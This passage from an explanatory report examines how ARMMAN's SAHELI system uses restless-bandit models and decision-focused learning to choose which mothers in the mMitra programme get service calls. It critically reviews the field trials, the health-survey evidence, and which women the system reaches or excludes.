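Health workers enrol women on home visits or at hospitals and enter their details in ARMMAN's database, which also receives the telephone company's log of each automated message. Once a week the system updates each mother's state and looks up her index. There are only 40 possible index values, one for each combination of 20 clusters and two states. The system computes them in advance, so a small rented server can rank all the mothers.

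Two filters clean the data first. One removes groups of women from the training records if their average engagement rose or fell by more than 20% within a week, because the team had traced such swings to network outages and similar events. The other excludes women who have not listened to any message in six weeks. According to ARMMAN, many of them had a wrong or disconnected number or were not pregnant, so calling them would achieve nothing.

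An app divides the list at random among the health workers according to how many hours they have that week. They call everyone on the list, trying each woman up to three times. The system chooses whom to call but not what to say. It also depends on ARMMAN's records staying in the expected form, and its results were once poor because the layout of the database had changed.

SAHELI also limits how often it calls the same woman, at first by requiring at least three weeks between calls. In pilot tests, 30% of the women who were not engaging began to engage after a first call, compared with 20% after a repeat call three weeks later. ARMMAN and the researchers raised the minimum wait to 12 weeks. Some of the women who began to engage would have done so without a call, so neither figure measures the benefit of calling. The repeat calls also went to women for whom the first had not worked, or not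 for long, and these women were probably harder to win back anyway.

The model represents the wait with "sleeping states", extra states that a woman passes through after a call and in which nobody can call her. A 12-week wait needs 26 states in all, which made the indexes slow to compute. Verma and colleagues therefore treated the wait as permanent when computing them, which cut the number of states to four and made the calculation 25 times faster. They argued that anything after 12 weeks counts for almost nothing. That is true if b is 0.59, since a week of listening 12 weeks away then counts for about 0.2% as much as one today. If b were 0.9, it would count for 28% as much, and the approximation would be much less accurate.

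*Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) reports that the deployed system later allowed only one call per woman, as did the paper's own study, because ARMMAN discouraged repeat calls to women whose listening had not changed. Staff can call only a fraction of the women who join, so calling one woman twice means another gets no call. But a woman who is called in the wrong week, or whose circumstances change afterwards, doesn't get another call.

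### How concentrated the choices are

Every woman in the same cluster and state has the same index, so the system works down the list a cluster at a time. In the first week of the pilot, the model chose women from 4 of the 40 clusters, while calling in order of enrolment covered 20. The model chose 60 women from a single cluster, more than a quarter of an average week's 225 calls. If the clusters were about the same size, those four would have held roughly a tenth of the women.

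The model chose clusters in which a call had a high estimated chance of getting a woman to engage. In the second week it chose women from seven clusters, probably in part because those it had just called had to wait for another call. Women called by enrolment date came from a mix of clusters much like the whole group's.

A rule that prioritizes the women expected to benefit most should concentrate calls if some women gain far more than others. But if the system overestimates the benefit for one cluster, a large share of the week's calls goes to women who gain little. The pilot model didn't learn from the calls as staff made them, so it couldn't correct such an error along the way. An underestimate can persist because staff may never call the women in that cluster.

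### Decision-focused learning

The pilot model was trained to predict the four probabilities as accurately as possible, and its predictions were then used to rank mothers. Researchers call this two-stage learning. Its weakness is that more accurate predictions don't always lead to better choices about whom to call. Suppose staff have one call left and two mothers with the same carry-over r. A call would raise Farida's chance of engaging by 30 percentage points and Gita's by 26. If a model predicts 27 for Farida and 28 for Gita, it is off by only a few points, but staff would call Gita. If it predicts 50 and 40, it is much less accurate, but staff would call Farida, who would gain more.

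*Decision-Focused Evaluation* (2023) found that making predictions more accurate by the usual measures did not necessarily improve the choice of women to call in the system ARMMAN was using, and could make it worse. The paper recommends a measure based on Spearman's footrule, which adds up how many places each item in a ranking is from its correct position.

Decision-focused learning trains the model on the quality of the list instead. In the version that Wang and colleagues developed, a neural network predicts each woman's four probabilities from her enrolment details. The details amount to 14 facts about her, which the researchers coded as 43 inputs. The computer turns the probabilities into Whittle indexes, uses the indexes to choose women, and scores the choice against past records. It then works backwards to find how a small change in each of the network's settings would have changed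 the score:

change in score per change in settings = (score per choice) × (choice per index) × (index per probability) × (probability per setting).

Each bracket is a rate of change, such as how much the index changes when a probability changes slightly. The computer adjusts the settings many times, each time in the direction that raises the score.

Two of these rates were hard to obtain. With a strict cut-off at the top k, a tiny change in a woman's index usually leaves the list as it was, then at some point suddenly swaps one woman for another, so the cut-off gives no useful signal. During training, Wang and colleagues replaced it with a smooth version, in which a woman's chance of a place on the list rises gradually with her index. The second difficulty was that the computer finds the index by trial and error, which gives no rate of change. But once the computer knows the index, it can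 write it as the solution to a set of linear equations involving the probabilities and calculate the rate directly from them. The computation grows in proportion to the number of women. With earlier methods it grew exponentially, and they failed at 30 people.

The score is based on records of past calls, which don't show what would have happened if staff had called somebody else. The calculation gives more weight to weeks in which staff's choices matched the new list, much as Athey and colleagues did with the student reminders.

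Wang and colleagues tested the method on groups of 639 women from the pilot, with 18 calls a week for seven weeks. Using weighted records, they estimated that 126 calls chosen by two-stage learning led women to listen to about 15 more messages than they would have with no calls. Choosing women at random did about as well. With decision-focused learning, the gain was about 50 messages, although it predicted the probabilities less accurately. It also did better in a separate simulation.

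The test may have favored decision-focused learning, which was trained to do well on the same kind of weighted records, though from different women. Each woman had only one seven-week record, which the researchers had to split into single weeks, so the test provides little evidence about effects that build up over time. The two-stage model in this test was a neural network without clusters, so its poor results don't mean that the clustered model in the pilot did no better than chance.

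In artificial data, the advantage of decision-focused learning shrank as the number of past records grew. With enough records, an accurate model ranks nearly everyone correctly, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the two-stage method, which is simpler and takes less computation, may then be sufficient. With few records, the model can't be accurate about everyone, so it matters more which women it gets right. *Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Maternal and Child Health* (Verma, Mate and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in the field, decision-focused learning concentrated on predicting well for the women whose predictions most affected the final choice of whom to call.

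In 2023, Verma, Singh and colleagues wrote in *Expanding impact of mobile health programs* that they were adding decision-focused learning to SAHELI. SAHELI was using it to choose the women by the time Dasgupta and colleagues began their calls in February 2024.

The new method also picked different women. In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, those it chose were on average 17 weeks pregnant when they enrolled, compared with 24 weeks for those chosen by two-stage learning. 3% had already given birth, compared with 13%, and 53% had enrolled at a hospital rather than in the community, compared with 30%. The two groups did not differ significantly in income or education. The model probably favored women who enrolled early in pregnancy because calls to them were followed by more listening within the seven weeks of records it learned from. These women also have more messages ahead of them,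 which would be a good reason to prefer them, but the model can't have learned that from such a short period.

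## Did the calls chosen by the model improve listening and health?

The calls probably led women in mMitra to listen to more of their automated messages. It is much less certain that the calls improved anyone's health, or that the model chose better than a simple rule would have. Researchers tested the calls in five field comparisons between 2021 and 2024.

### The 2021 study

Mate and colleagues randomly divided 23,003 women who had enrolled in February and March 2021 into three groups of almost equal size. In the first group, health workers called the women the model ranked highest, about 225 a week. In the second, they called the same number in order of enrolment. The third group got no extra calls. After seven weeks, the health workers had called about 20% of the women in each of the first two groups. They didn't know which group a woman belonged to.

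The researchers measured "engagement drops". Each week they compared each woman's state with her state just before the study began, adding one drop if she had stopped engaging and subtracting one if she had started. The total is therefore the net number of weeks of engagement lost across all the women in a group. Over the seven weeks, the group without extra calls had 1,944 drops. The enrolment-order group had 101 fewer, and the model's group had 622 (32%) fewer. That is about 0.4 extra weeks of engagement for each call the model chose, and 0.06 for each call in order of enrolment.

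A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the calls had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05. The p-value was 0.044 for the model against no calls and 0.740 for enrolment order against no calls. It was 0.098 for the model against enrolment order, the only comparison that tests the ranking. Mate and colleagues counted this last result as significant by using a looser threshold of 0.1. Even for the model against no calls, the size of the effect is very uncertain, because a p-value of 0.044 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 20 to about 1,230 drops prevented.

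The groups also differed before the study began. In the week before it, 90 fewer women were engaging in the model's group than in the group without calls. Because the researchers counted drops from that starting point, the model's group had fewer women who could drop. Over seven weeks, a difference of 90 women amounts to 630 drops, about the same as the 622 the model appeared to prevent. The table uses the published counts to calculate each group's total weeks of engagement, assuming that the drops cover the seven weeks after the starting week.

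| Group | Women engaging at the start | Drops over seven weeks | Total weeks of engagement (7 × start − drops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls chosen by the model | 3,571 | 1,322 | 23,675 |
| Calls in order of enrolment | 3,647 | 1,843 | 23,686 |
| No extra calls | 3,661 | 1,944 | 23,683 |

The three groups had almost exactly the same engagement during the study, but the calls may still have helped. If the women in the model's group were less keen listeners, the calls helped them catch up. But if they had just had a bad week before the study, much of the gap would have closed without any calls, through regression to the mean. Both explanations are probably partly right, so the model's calls probably prevented fewer than 622 drops. Comparing women who began in the same state would have largely solved this problem, but Mate and colleagues adjusted only for enrolment details.

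Among women who were not engaging when staff called them in the first week, 31.2% of those chosen by the model were engaging by the seventh week, compared with 13.7% of those called in order of enrolment. But the two lists contained different women, and some of those the model chose might have been more likely to start listening again even without a call.

### SAHELI in everyday use

After SAHELI went into use, Verma and colleagues compared 5,000 women who had enrolled between February and April 2022 with a "holdout" group of the same size from the same months, whom nobody called. The two groups started with the same number of engaging women and had similar social backgrounds. After three months, the SAHELI group had about 300 (30.5%) fewer engagement drops. Verma and colleagues don't report a p-value or say whether they chose the holdout group at random.

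They also report that the SAHELI group had 46.4% higher "content exposure" and listened for 60,000 more seconds in total. These figures are hard to reconcile if the percentage refers to all listening. Spread over 5,000 women, 60,000 seconds is 12 seconds each in three months. If even a quarter of the holdout women had listened for 30 seconds a week, their total would have been 450,000 seconds, and another 60,000 would be an increase of only 13%. The 46.4% may instead be the share of the usual decline in listening that the calls prevented. Either way, the average gain was small, which is unsurprising when staff can call only some of the women.

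### The decision-focused learning trial

A more careful trial began later in 2022. Verma and colleagues took 9,000 women who had enrolled between April and June and had listened to at least one message in the previous 30 days. They split the women into three groups of 3,000 with the same mix of backgrounds and starting states, which avoids the problem with the 2021 study. One group got no service calls. In the other two, staff called 300 women a week for six weeks. Two-stage learning chose whom to call in one of these groups, and decision-focused learning chose in the other. The researchers then tracked all three groups for four more weeks.

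The group without calls had 1,765 engagement drops over the ten weeks. Calls chosen by decision-focused learning prevented 560 of them, or about 31% (p = 0.024). Calls chosen by two-stage learning prevented 181, or 10% (p = 0.48). On average, each call added about 0.31 weeks of engagement with decision-focused learning and 0.10 weeks with two-stage learning.

One significant result and one insignificant result don't show that decision-focused learning beat two-stage learning. The published p-values imply that the gap of 379 drops between the two methods would have a p-value of roughly 0.13. Verma and colleagues report a significant difference on another measure. Women called under decision-focused learning listened to 17 seconds more of each message in the two weeks after the call than in the two weeks before, compared with about 7 seconds for two-stage learning. But this measure has no uncalled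 group, so it also counts women who would have started listening again without a call.

Verma and colleagues also used the women's behavior during the trial to estimate which of them should have been at the top of the list. About 41% of the women whom decision-focused learning ranked at the top were on this ideal list, compared with 22% for two-stage learning. This is better evidence that decision-focused learning ranked women more accurately, although the ideal list is only an estimate from a few weeks of records.

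The trial had no group of women called at random or in order of enrolment, so nobody has tested decision-focused learning in the field against a rule that needs no model. Verma and colleagues used the two-stage method as the main comparison because it had done better than enrolment order in 2021. But the 2021 result was uncertain, and the two-stage method had no clear effect in this trial.

### How to test a ranked list

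Ordinary methods poorly measure the effect of calling women from a ranked list, because most women in the group never get a call. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation* (Boehmer, Nair and colleagues, 2024) proposed a better method and applied it to the decision-focused learning trial.

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 women, staff call 100 women in one group, and each call adds one week of listening. That group's average rises by only 0.1 weeks. If listening time typically varies by about 3 weeks from one woman to the next, chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.13 weeks between the groups, so the effect would be almost impossible to detect. Most of that random variation comes from the 900 women nobody called, who provide no information about the calls' effect.

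Boehmer and colleagues instead run the same ranking on the control group, without calling anyone. They then compare the 100 women whom staff called with the 100 women in the control group whom the model would have chosen:

effect of a call = average outcome of the women selected and called − average outcome of the women who would have been selected.

The effect is now one week, which is easy to see because chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.42 weeks. This method is the subgroup estimator. Multiplying its result by the share of women who were called gives the average effect across the whole group, so the two methods estimate the same quantity.

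Ranking also violates an assumption of standard statistical formulas, that one woman's result doesn't depend on anyone else's. When places are limited, adding a woman with a high index to the group takes a call away from somebody else. Boehmer and colleagues showed mathematically that reliable confidence intervals are still possible in large groups. In simulated trials, their 95% intervals contained the true effect 93.5% to 94.7% of the time and were usually about a third as wide as those from the older method. The older method sometimes needed groups ten times as large to be as precise.

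They then reanalysed the decision-focused learning trial. Over ten weeks, the average effect of a call chosen by two-stage learning was not distinguishable from zero. For decision-focused learning, the lower end of the confidence interval was around zero, so the result was borderline. Staff had called 60% of the women in each group, far more than ARMMAN could normally reach, and many of the later calls probably went to women who had less to gain. Calls chosen by decision-focused learning had a clear positive effect among women called in the first week, and also among all those called in the first two, three, four or five weeks. Early calls chosen by two-stage learning also had a significant effect, but only after adjusting for the women's backgrounds.

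Boehmer and colleagues chose these cut-offs after the trial. Their unadjusted result for the first week alone is the most secure because their mathematical proof covers it. The method for several weeks of calls goes beyond that proof, although it worked in simulations. They also followed the women for 25 weeks instead of ten and found larger effects, which suggests that a call can change a woman's listening for months.

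Their method estimates how a call affects the women on a list, compared with no call. To find out whether that list is better than another, researchers would also need to know how calls affect other women. They could learn this from a trial in which staff called everyone in a randomly chosen group, and could then use the results to compare any number of lists. Such a trial would need many more calls per participant, but could have fewer participants.

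### What the automated messages achieve

Service calls are meant to improve health by getting women to listen to the automated messages, so they help only if the messages work. *Effects of an mHealth voice message service (mMitra) on maternal health knowledge* (Murthy, Chandrasekharan and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of the messages from before ARMMAN used any model. The study enrolled 2,016 pregnant women in two areas of Mumbai in 2015 and sent the messages to three of every four.

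Murthy and colleagues compared 22 health practices after the women had given birth. The women who got messages did better on four of them: having a tetanus injection, consulting a doctor about bleeding, saving money for the delivery and giving birth in hospital. They did worse on two: resting regularly during pregnancy and having a skilled attendant at a home birth. Only one measure of knowledge improved more among the women who got messages.

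About one of the 22 comparisons would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance, so six is more than chance would explain. Saving money, hospital birth and the lower rate of rest would still pass a strict correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons to give 0.0023. Hospital birth matters most for health, and its odds were 2.5 times as high among women who got messages.

The study enrolled women in a fixed pattern, which is less secure than a lottery because staff could know which group the next woman would join. At the start, women who got messages were more likely to have a phone, a job and a husband who could read. The analysis left out 229 women who should have got messages but said they never had, and they may have differed from the rest. Murthy and colleagues had planned to measure anaemia as their main outcome, but too many health cards lacked the necessary records.

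A companion paper, *The Impact of an mHealth Voice Message Service (mMitra) on Infant Care*, found better infant care and a trend towards higher birth weight, according to ARMMAN's *Research, Monitoring and Evaluation Model*. Together, the studies suggest that the messages change some of the behaviour they cover, but not most of it.

### The first health survey

Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues (2024) were the first to try to link service calls to health, in *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions on Health*. They divided 60,464 women who enrolled in late 2022 into a group that could get calls and a control group that could not. Between November 2022 and February 2023, staff called about 12,000 women selected by a model trained with decision-focused learning. The model also selected women in the control group, but nobody called them.

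Listening clearly improved among women who later answered a survey call. Those selected for a service call listened to 7.43 seconds more of each message than their counterparts in the control group, which added up to 89 seconds over the next 12 messages (95% confidence interval 46 to 133 seconds, p = 0.00006). This is the strongest evidence that the calls increase listening, although it covers only women who answered the survey.

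The survey, which ran from September to November 2023, covered women who had given birth since the call and had little schooling, a low household income or no phone of their own. Interviewers phoned 6,448 of them and 3,376 answered. The researchers matched each woman who had taken a service call with a woman in the control group who was similar in earlier listening, stage of pregnancy and number of previous children.

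The differences in health knowledge and behaviour were small, so Dasgupta and colleagues looked at 218 women whose listening had risen relative to other women's after the call. These women scored higher than their matches on all but one of the 20 questions, but the difference in total score was not significant (p = 0.13). The comparison was also probably biased in favour of the calls, because the researchers required listening to have risen among the called women but not among their matches, and women who start listening more for any reason may also know more about health. The researchers concluded that they needed a larger and better-designed trial.

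### The 2023–24 trial

That trial is the main evidence that the calls affect health. Dasgupta and colleagues divided 34,453 women who had enrolled between October and December 2023 into two arms balanced by stage of pregnancy and recent listening. Staff made service calls to one arm between February and April 2024. As in the earlier survey, the model also listed women in the control arm, but staff did not call them.

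After the researchers removed inactive women, 19,970 remained. The table follows the women whom the model selected from them.

| Stage | Arm with service calls | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by the model | 4,495 | 4,495 |
| Answered the service call | 3,469 | No calls made; all 4,495 kept |
| Gave birth after the date of the call | 1,496 | 1,901 |
| Answered the survey | 701 | 850 |

Interviewers surveyed the women between June and October 2024 without knowing which arm each woman was in. About 16% of the women selected in the calls arm and 19% of those selected in the control arm answered. Most of the others had given birth before the survey call, which does not in itself cause bias.

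The researchers then matched women in the two arms who had enrolled in the same month and whose Whittle indices, the numbers used to choose whom to call, differed by at most 0.01. Two women with nearly the same index had about the same priority for a call, so the uncalled woman should show what would have happened to the called woman without one. Matching on the index also meant the researchers didn't have to decide by hand which details to match on.

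The main results cover women who enrolled in October and November. The table shows the three results that Dasgupta and colleagues emphasise and three others from the same survey.

| Survey answer | Control | Called | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking calcium after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Still taking iron after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Correct answer on the baby's birth weight | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |
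| Baby should be fed at night | 98.2% | 96.2% | 0.103 |
| Took the recommended calcium during pregnancy | 83.6% | 83.4% | 0.993 |
| Heard mMitra messages regularly | 71.3% | 72.8% | 0.663 |

Listening also improved in the arm that got calls, rising by 3.6% after the date of the call, while it fell by 8.5% in the control arm.

If the calls raised calcium use by six percentage points, roughly one more woman would take calcium for every 16 who answered, and the calls would be well worth making. But there are several reasons to doubt the health results.

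### Problems with the health results

The iron result is not significant by the usual standard, although Dasgupta and colleagues call it significant. The called women did worse on night feeding, and the p-value for that result is almost the same, so if the iron result counts as a benefit, the night feeding result should count as a harm.

The birth-weight question mostly measures whether the baby weighed enough, though Dasgupta and colleagues treat it as a test of whether the mother knows the weight. About 99% of women in both arms said they knew it. The scoring counts an answer as correct if the baby weighed 2.5 kg or more, the usual cutoff for low birth weight, so a mother who accurately reported 2.2 kg would be marked wrong. The result therefore suggests that fewer of the called women had small babies, 16.4% compared with 23.4%. This would be a more important finding than better knowledge,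 but a fall of almost a third is a lot to expect from one phone call during pregnancy.

The researchers also report 22 comparisons and don't appear to have corrected for making so many. If the calls had no effect and the questions were unrelated, there would be a 68% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 and a 30% chance of two or more. The trial had two. The smaller one, 0.008, is well above 0.0023, the threshold after correcting for 22 comparisons. The women who were called scored higher on 15 of the 22 questions, which is suggestive but could also be chance.

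Among the women who enrolled in December, more than a third of those in the trial, health did not differ significantly between the arms. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that these women already listened more, so they had less to learn from extra listening. This is plausible, since the messages repeat important advice. But the researchers offered this explanation after seeing the results, and they don't say that they had planned to report the first two months separately. In the December group, too, listening improved more among the women who were called than among the control women, so here better listening did not lead to a measurable change in health.

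Another problem is that the researchers dropped women who didn't answer the service call from the arm that was called, but kept everyone selected in the control arm. About 23% of the women selected for a call didn't answer. The control arm must have contained similar women, who may be harder to reach, busier or less interested in health advice. Matching on the Whittle index doesn't remove them, because the index estimates how much a call would increase listening, not whether a woman will pick up the phone or take her tablets. The method of Boehmer and colleagues compares everyone selected in each arm, so their proof doesn't cover a comparison that drops women from only one arm.

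Dasgupta and colleagues left out the women who didn't answer because including them would dilute the effect. But there is a standard way to allow for this. If an unanswered call has no effect, then

effect on women who answer = difference between everyone selected in each arm ÷ share who answered.

Of the women selected, 77% answered, so a true effect of 6.2 points on those who answered would appear as a difference of about 4.8 points in a comparison of everyone selected. This difference would be harder to detect, but the comparison would be fair.

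This flaw probably doesn't explain the whole calcium result. If the calls did nothing and 23% of the surveyed control women would not have answered a service call, only about 4% of those women could have been taking calcium, compared with 30.6% of the others, to produce the gap. That is unlikely, and many women who would have missed a service call would also have missed the survey call. But even a small bias could make the result statistically insignificant. The published standard errors imply that the comparison included about 450 called women and 490 control women. If two or three fewer of the called women had reported taking calcium, the p-value would have risen above 0.05.

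The answers are also self-reported. Murthy and colleagues compared women's answers with their health cards and found large gaps. More than 67% of the women said they had taken calcium during pregnancy, but none of the cards showed that a clinic had given or prescribed it. More than 90% reported at least three antenatal visits, but only 20% of the cards recorded that many. Clinics may have kept poor records, but a woman who has had a friendly call from ARMMAN may also be more inclined to give its interviewer the answer she thinks ARMMAN wants. Keeping the interviewers unaware of who had been called doesn't prevent this, because the women knew whether they had been called.

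It is also unclear whether more listening could have produced so large an effect. In the first health survey, a call added about 89 seconds of listening over 12 messages totaling about 12 minutes. That equals one woman in eight going from hearing none of the messages to hearing all of them. If calls raised calcium use by six points in this way alone, about half of those women would have had to start taking calcium because of the messages. The conversation with the health worker may have helped directly, or the call may have corrected a delivery date so that advice came at the right time. If neither happened, the true effect is probably smaller than six points.

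Finally, the control arm got no service calls, so even if the health results are right, they show only that calls help the women the model chooses. Calling women in order of enrolment might have raised calcium use just as much. Dasgupta and colleagues say they compared the calls only with no calls because earlier studies had already shown that the model improves listening. But those studies measured listening, and the women whose listening improves most may not be the women whose health improves most.

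The text of the paper also says that staff made about 12,000 calls in this trial. That can't be right, because the model selected only 4,495 women for calls and each could get only one. The weekly rates in the paper add up to about 3,500 calls, close to the 3,469 women who answered. The 12,000 is about 35% of all 34,453 women, including the control arm, so the researchers may have applied their target of calling 35% to the wrong total. The first health survey also called 12,000 women. The error doesn't affect the survey results, but using the 12,000 figure to calculate the cost of each additional woman taking calcium would overestimate that cost about threefold.

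### Newer evidence

No later trial has resolved these doubts. In their 2026 review of the whole project, Verma and colleagues report the same health results and add that interviewers phoned 3,024 women and completed 1,554 interviews. They conclude that better engagement led directly to better health behaviour, but the evidence does not support so strong a claim. ARMMAN's list of its research contains no newer trial of the service calls.

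## Which mothers did the system call, and which could it never call?

Women with no schooling got about twice their share of SAHELI's service calls, and households in one low-income bracket got about a third more than theirs. ARMMAN wanted this, but the system's objective didn't require it. These figures don't show who picked up or whose listening improved, and they leave out women who could never have been on the call list because they had no phone, had given a number that no longer worked, or had stopped answering.

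### Who got the calls

After SAHELI went into use, Verma and colleagues compared the women it chose with all the women enrolled. Women with no formal education were 2.8% of those enrolled and 5.5% of those called. Women from households earning 5,000 to 10,000 rupees a month were about 30% of those enrolled and almost 40% of those called.

At 20,000 enrolments and 4,300 calls a month, about 560 newly enrolled women would have no schooling, and they would get about 240 of the calls. If nobody got more than one call, 42% of them would be called, compared with 21% of the women who had been to school. Most women would get no call, even among those with no schooling.

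The income figure is harder to interpret because Verma and colleagues give no number in their text for households earning less than 5,000 rupees, which are poorer still. The calls could have gone disproportionately to fairly poor women while missing the poorest. Verma and colleagues also give no margins of error, but chance is unlikely to explain the education result. Even if they had counted only 5,000 called women, the 5.5% would have a margin of error of about 0.6 points either way.

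### Why the pattern could change

The system gives equal weight to every woman's listening and uses education and income only to place her in a cluster. Women with little schooling probably got more calls because many of them were in clusters where the estimated benefit of a call was high. New training data could change those estimates. Because the system picks women a cluster at a time, much of this pattern could disappear if one cluster fell below the cut-off. Verma and colleagues say future work could build ARMMAN's priorities into the objective.

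The pattern may not have existed a year earlier. In *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health*, Jain, Varakantham and colleagues (2024) used data from 2021 and interviewed ARMMAN staff. They learned that the algorithm was giving similar priority to mothers with very different risks of pregnancy complications, which they estimated from education, income and phone ownership. They thought this was wrong because lower-risk mothers have more resources and more people to rely on. They measured disadvantage differently from Verma and colleagues, so the two findings aren't directly comparable.

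Awarding more points when a high-risk mother listens does not guarantee that she will be called. When Jain and colleagues simulated points set by hand, 388 of 597 high-risk women had no chance of a call. They proposed instead that staff give broad instructions, such as moving calls from one category of women to another, and that a program calculate the points needed to carry them out. With either method, someone still has to check which women are selected.

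The published check also predates the switch to decision-focused learning. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues, the women this method chose were similar in income and education to those the older method chose, but differed in language and phone ownership. Wang and colleagues thought these differences had little to do with social disadvantage, but ARMMAN counts a woman who doesn't own her phone as high-risk. Verma and colleagues' 2026 review of the whole project gives no newer breakdown of who got calls.

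### Who answers and who gains

A group can get more than its share of the calls but less than its share of the benefit. The first two rows of the table use SAHELI's figures for education and a week of 1,000 calls, and the last two rows are invented.

| | Women with no schooling | Women with some schooling | Share with no schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 2.8% | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| Called | 55 | 945 | 5.5% |
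| Answered (60% and 80%) | 33 | 756 | 4.2% |
| Began listening because of the call (15% and 25% of those who answered) | 5 | 189 | 2.6% |

In this example, women with no schooling get twice their share of the calls but slightly less than their share of the benefit. In reality, they could just as well benefit more per call than other women, since having somebody explain the messages may help women with little schooling more.

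In the 2023–24 trial, 77% of the women whom the model selected for a call answered it, but Dasgupta and colleagues don't report whether the others were poorer or had less schooling. Evidence from Kilkari, a free national service that sends weekly recorded health calls to pregnant women and new mothers, suggests that they may have been poorer. ARMMAN runs Kilkari with India's health ministry. *Can health information through mobile phones close the divide in health behaviours* (Mohan, Scott and colleagues, 2021) analysed a randomised trial of the service in four districts of Madhya Pradesh. By the fifth attempt, Kilkari had reached 60% of subscribers in the richest fifth but 40% of those in the poorest fifth.

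SAHELI's health workers stop calling after three attempts. If women answer service calls in the same pattern, poorer women miss more conversations because of that limit than richer women do. The comparison is rough, because people may treat a live caller differently from a recording, and most mMitra mothers live in or near large cities.

The best evidence on who gains from the calls comes from comparing women by how much they listened beforehand. *SAHELI for Mobile Health Programs in Maternal and Child Care*, by Verma, Singh and colleagues, returns to the 5,000 women in the SAHELI group and the holdout group, which received no calls, and splits each group into quarters by listening time in the month before the calls began. In the lowest quarter, listening rose over three months by 69 seconds per woman in the SAHELI group and 30 seconds in the holdout group, a difference of 39 seconds.

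The average gain across all four quarters was about 12 seconds, so the other three quarters must have averaged about 3 seconds. About four fifths of the extra listening therefore came from the women who had listened least. The 30-second rise in the holdout group is probably regression to the mean.

This doesn't show that a call helps low listeners more than other women. The system mostly chooses women who have stopped listening, so the lowest quarter probably got more calls. The gain is also small, less than one message in three months. Verma and colleagues found that women later in pregnancy gained more, although in simulation decision-focused learning chose women earlier in pregnancy than the older method did. The 46.4% rise in "content exposure" reported for SAHELI refers to a smaller fall in listening. By their figures, listening in the holdout group fell by 127,711 seconds in total,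 and SAHELI prevented the equivalent of 46.4% of that fall.

Nobody has published the effect of the service calls separately by education, income or language. ARMMAN records all three at enrolment and has telephone logs for every woman, so researchers could estimate it. They would need to use broad groups because narrow ones would be small. If 5.5% of the women selected in the 2023–24 trial had no schooling, there would be about 250 such women in each arm, and only about 40 among the called women who answered the health survey.

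In *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions*, Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues (2024) counted a broader group of women as high-risk: those who had not reached grade 10, whose families earned less than 10,000 rupees a month, or who did not own the phone. About half of the women in mMitra met at least one of these conditions. They surveyed only these women, and the calls increased listening among those who answered, so disadvantaged women can gain from a call. Researchers could use the telephone logs from the same trial to compare the two halves and find out whether disadvantaged women gain more or less than the others.

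### Women without a usable phone

SAHELI can rank only the women in ARMMAN's database, and a woman needs a phone number to be in it. She may not be able to use her household's phone. Mohan, Bashingwa and colleagues (2020), in *Does having a mobile phone matter?*, analysed a national survey and found a gap of 45% between household ownership and women's own access. The gap was 49% in rural areas and 15% in urban areas, so this barrier is probably lower for mMitra than for a rural service. According to *Dialing into health*, a later round of the survey found that only about half of Indian women aged 15 to 49 owned and used a mobile phone.

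The table shows the gaps, in percentage points, that Mohan and colleagues report between social groups in the 2015 survey. Scheduled tribes are Indigenous communities that Indian law recognises as disadvantaged, and the general category covers castes with no such status.

| Groups compared | Gap in household phone ownership | Gap in women's access to a phone |
|---|---|---|
| General category and scheduled tribes | 15.4 | 27.1 |
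| Richest and poorest | 21 | 47 |
| Higher education and no schooling | 13.9 | 55.3 |

The gaps in women's own phone access are much wider than those in household phone ownership, and they are widest between women with different levels of education. Women with no schooling may therefore make up only 2.8% of mMitra's enrolment partly because many such women have no phone to enrol with. SAHELI's check can't detect this, because it compares women who got calls with women who enrolled.

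Some of the people who designed Kilkari expected this problem. *Using behavioural design and theories of change to integrate communication solutions* explains that even a simple voice call excludes families without phones, so the original plan also relied on health workers' visits, mass media and community events. But Mohan and colleagues report that states adopted these programmes at different times and that some of the programmes never expanded. Kilkari therefore often ran without the face-to-face work meant to reach families it could not phone.

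Having a phone some of the time may not be enough to receive automated health calls. India's telecoms regulator requires automated calls to come at socially acceptable hours, so the Kilkari trial enrolled only women who had access to a phone between 7 a.m. and 8 p.m. A woman whose husband took the only phone to work could not join. The women in the trial resembled other rural women in the state who had phones, but differed sharply in education and caste from those without phones.

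### Women whom the rules remove

Some enrolled women are ineligible for a service call. SAHELI excludes anyone who hasn't listened to a message in the past six weeks. The 2023–24 trial required a woman to have been enrolled for at least three weeks and to have answered at least one message in the previous four. Dasgupta and colleagues explain that the four-week rule was meant to ensure that her number still worked. SAHELI's six-week rule was partly for the same reason.

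Of the 34,453 women who enrolled in the trial, the researchers removed 14,483 (42%) as inactive before the model selected anyone. The model then selected 8,990 of the remaining 19,970 across both arms and passed over 10,980. So inactivity excluded more women than the model's ranking did.

A call could probably have helped some of the inactive women by changing the hour of their messages or correcting a phone number. But a woman who misses every message because she is at work looks the same in the logs as a dead number. She can still ask for help by leaving a free missed call, as Verma and colleagues note, but few women do. A woman whose number ARMMAN has wrong gets no messages to remind her that the service exists.

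Neither the SAHELI papers nor the trial reports the education or income of the women these rules removed. Mohan and colleagues suggest that poorer and less educated women in Kilkari change numbers more often, have more trouble keeping a phone charged and in credit, and are less able to answer during the day. If that is also true in mMitra, the rules remove a disproportionate share of disadvantaged women.

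ARMMAN could test the rule by calling a random sample of the women it excludes. With 400 calls, less than half a week's capacity, it could estimate, to within about five percentage points, the share who can be reached. If a third answered, the rule would be excluding many women who could be helped, but if almost none did, it would be justified.

Kilkari's rule is stricter because it ends the recorded messages too. *Improving Health Information Access in the World's Largest Maternal Mobile Health Program* (Lalan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the service automatically drops anyone who listens to less than 25% of her messages for six weeks in a row. This frees lines for other subscribers. But on average about 23% of subscribers don't pick up in a given week, even after nine attempts. More than half of the women who enrolled in the state of Odisha in January 2022 were dropped within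 six months.

### From exposure to effect in Kilkari

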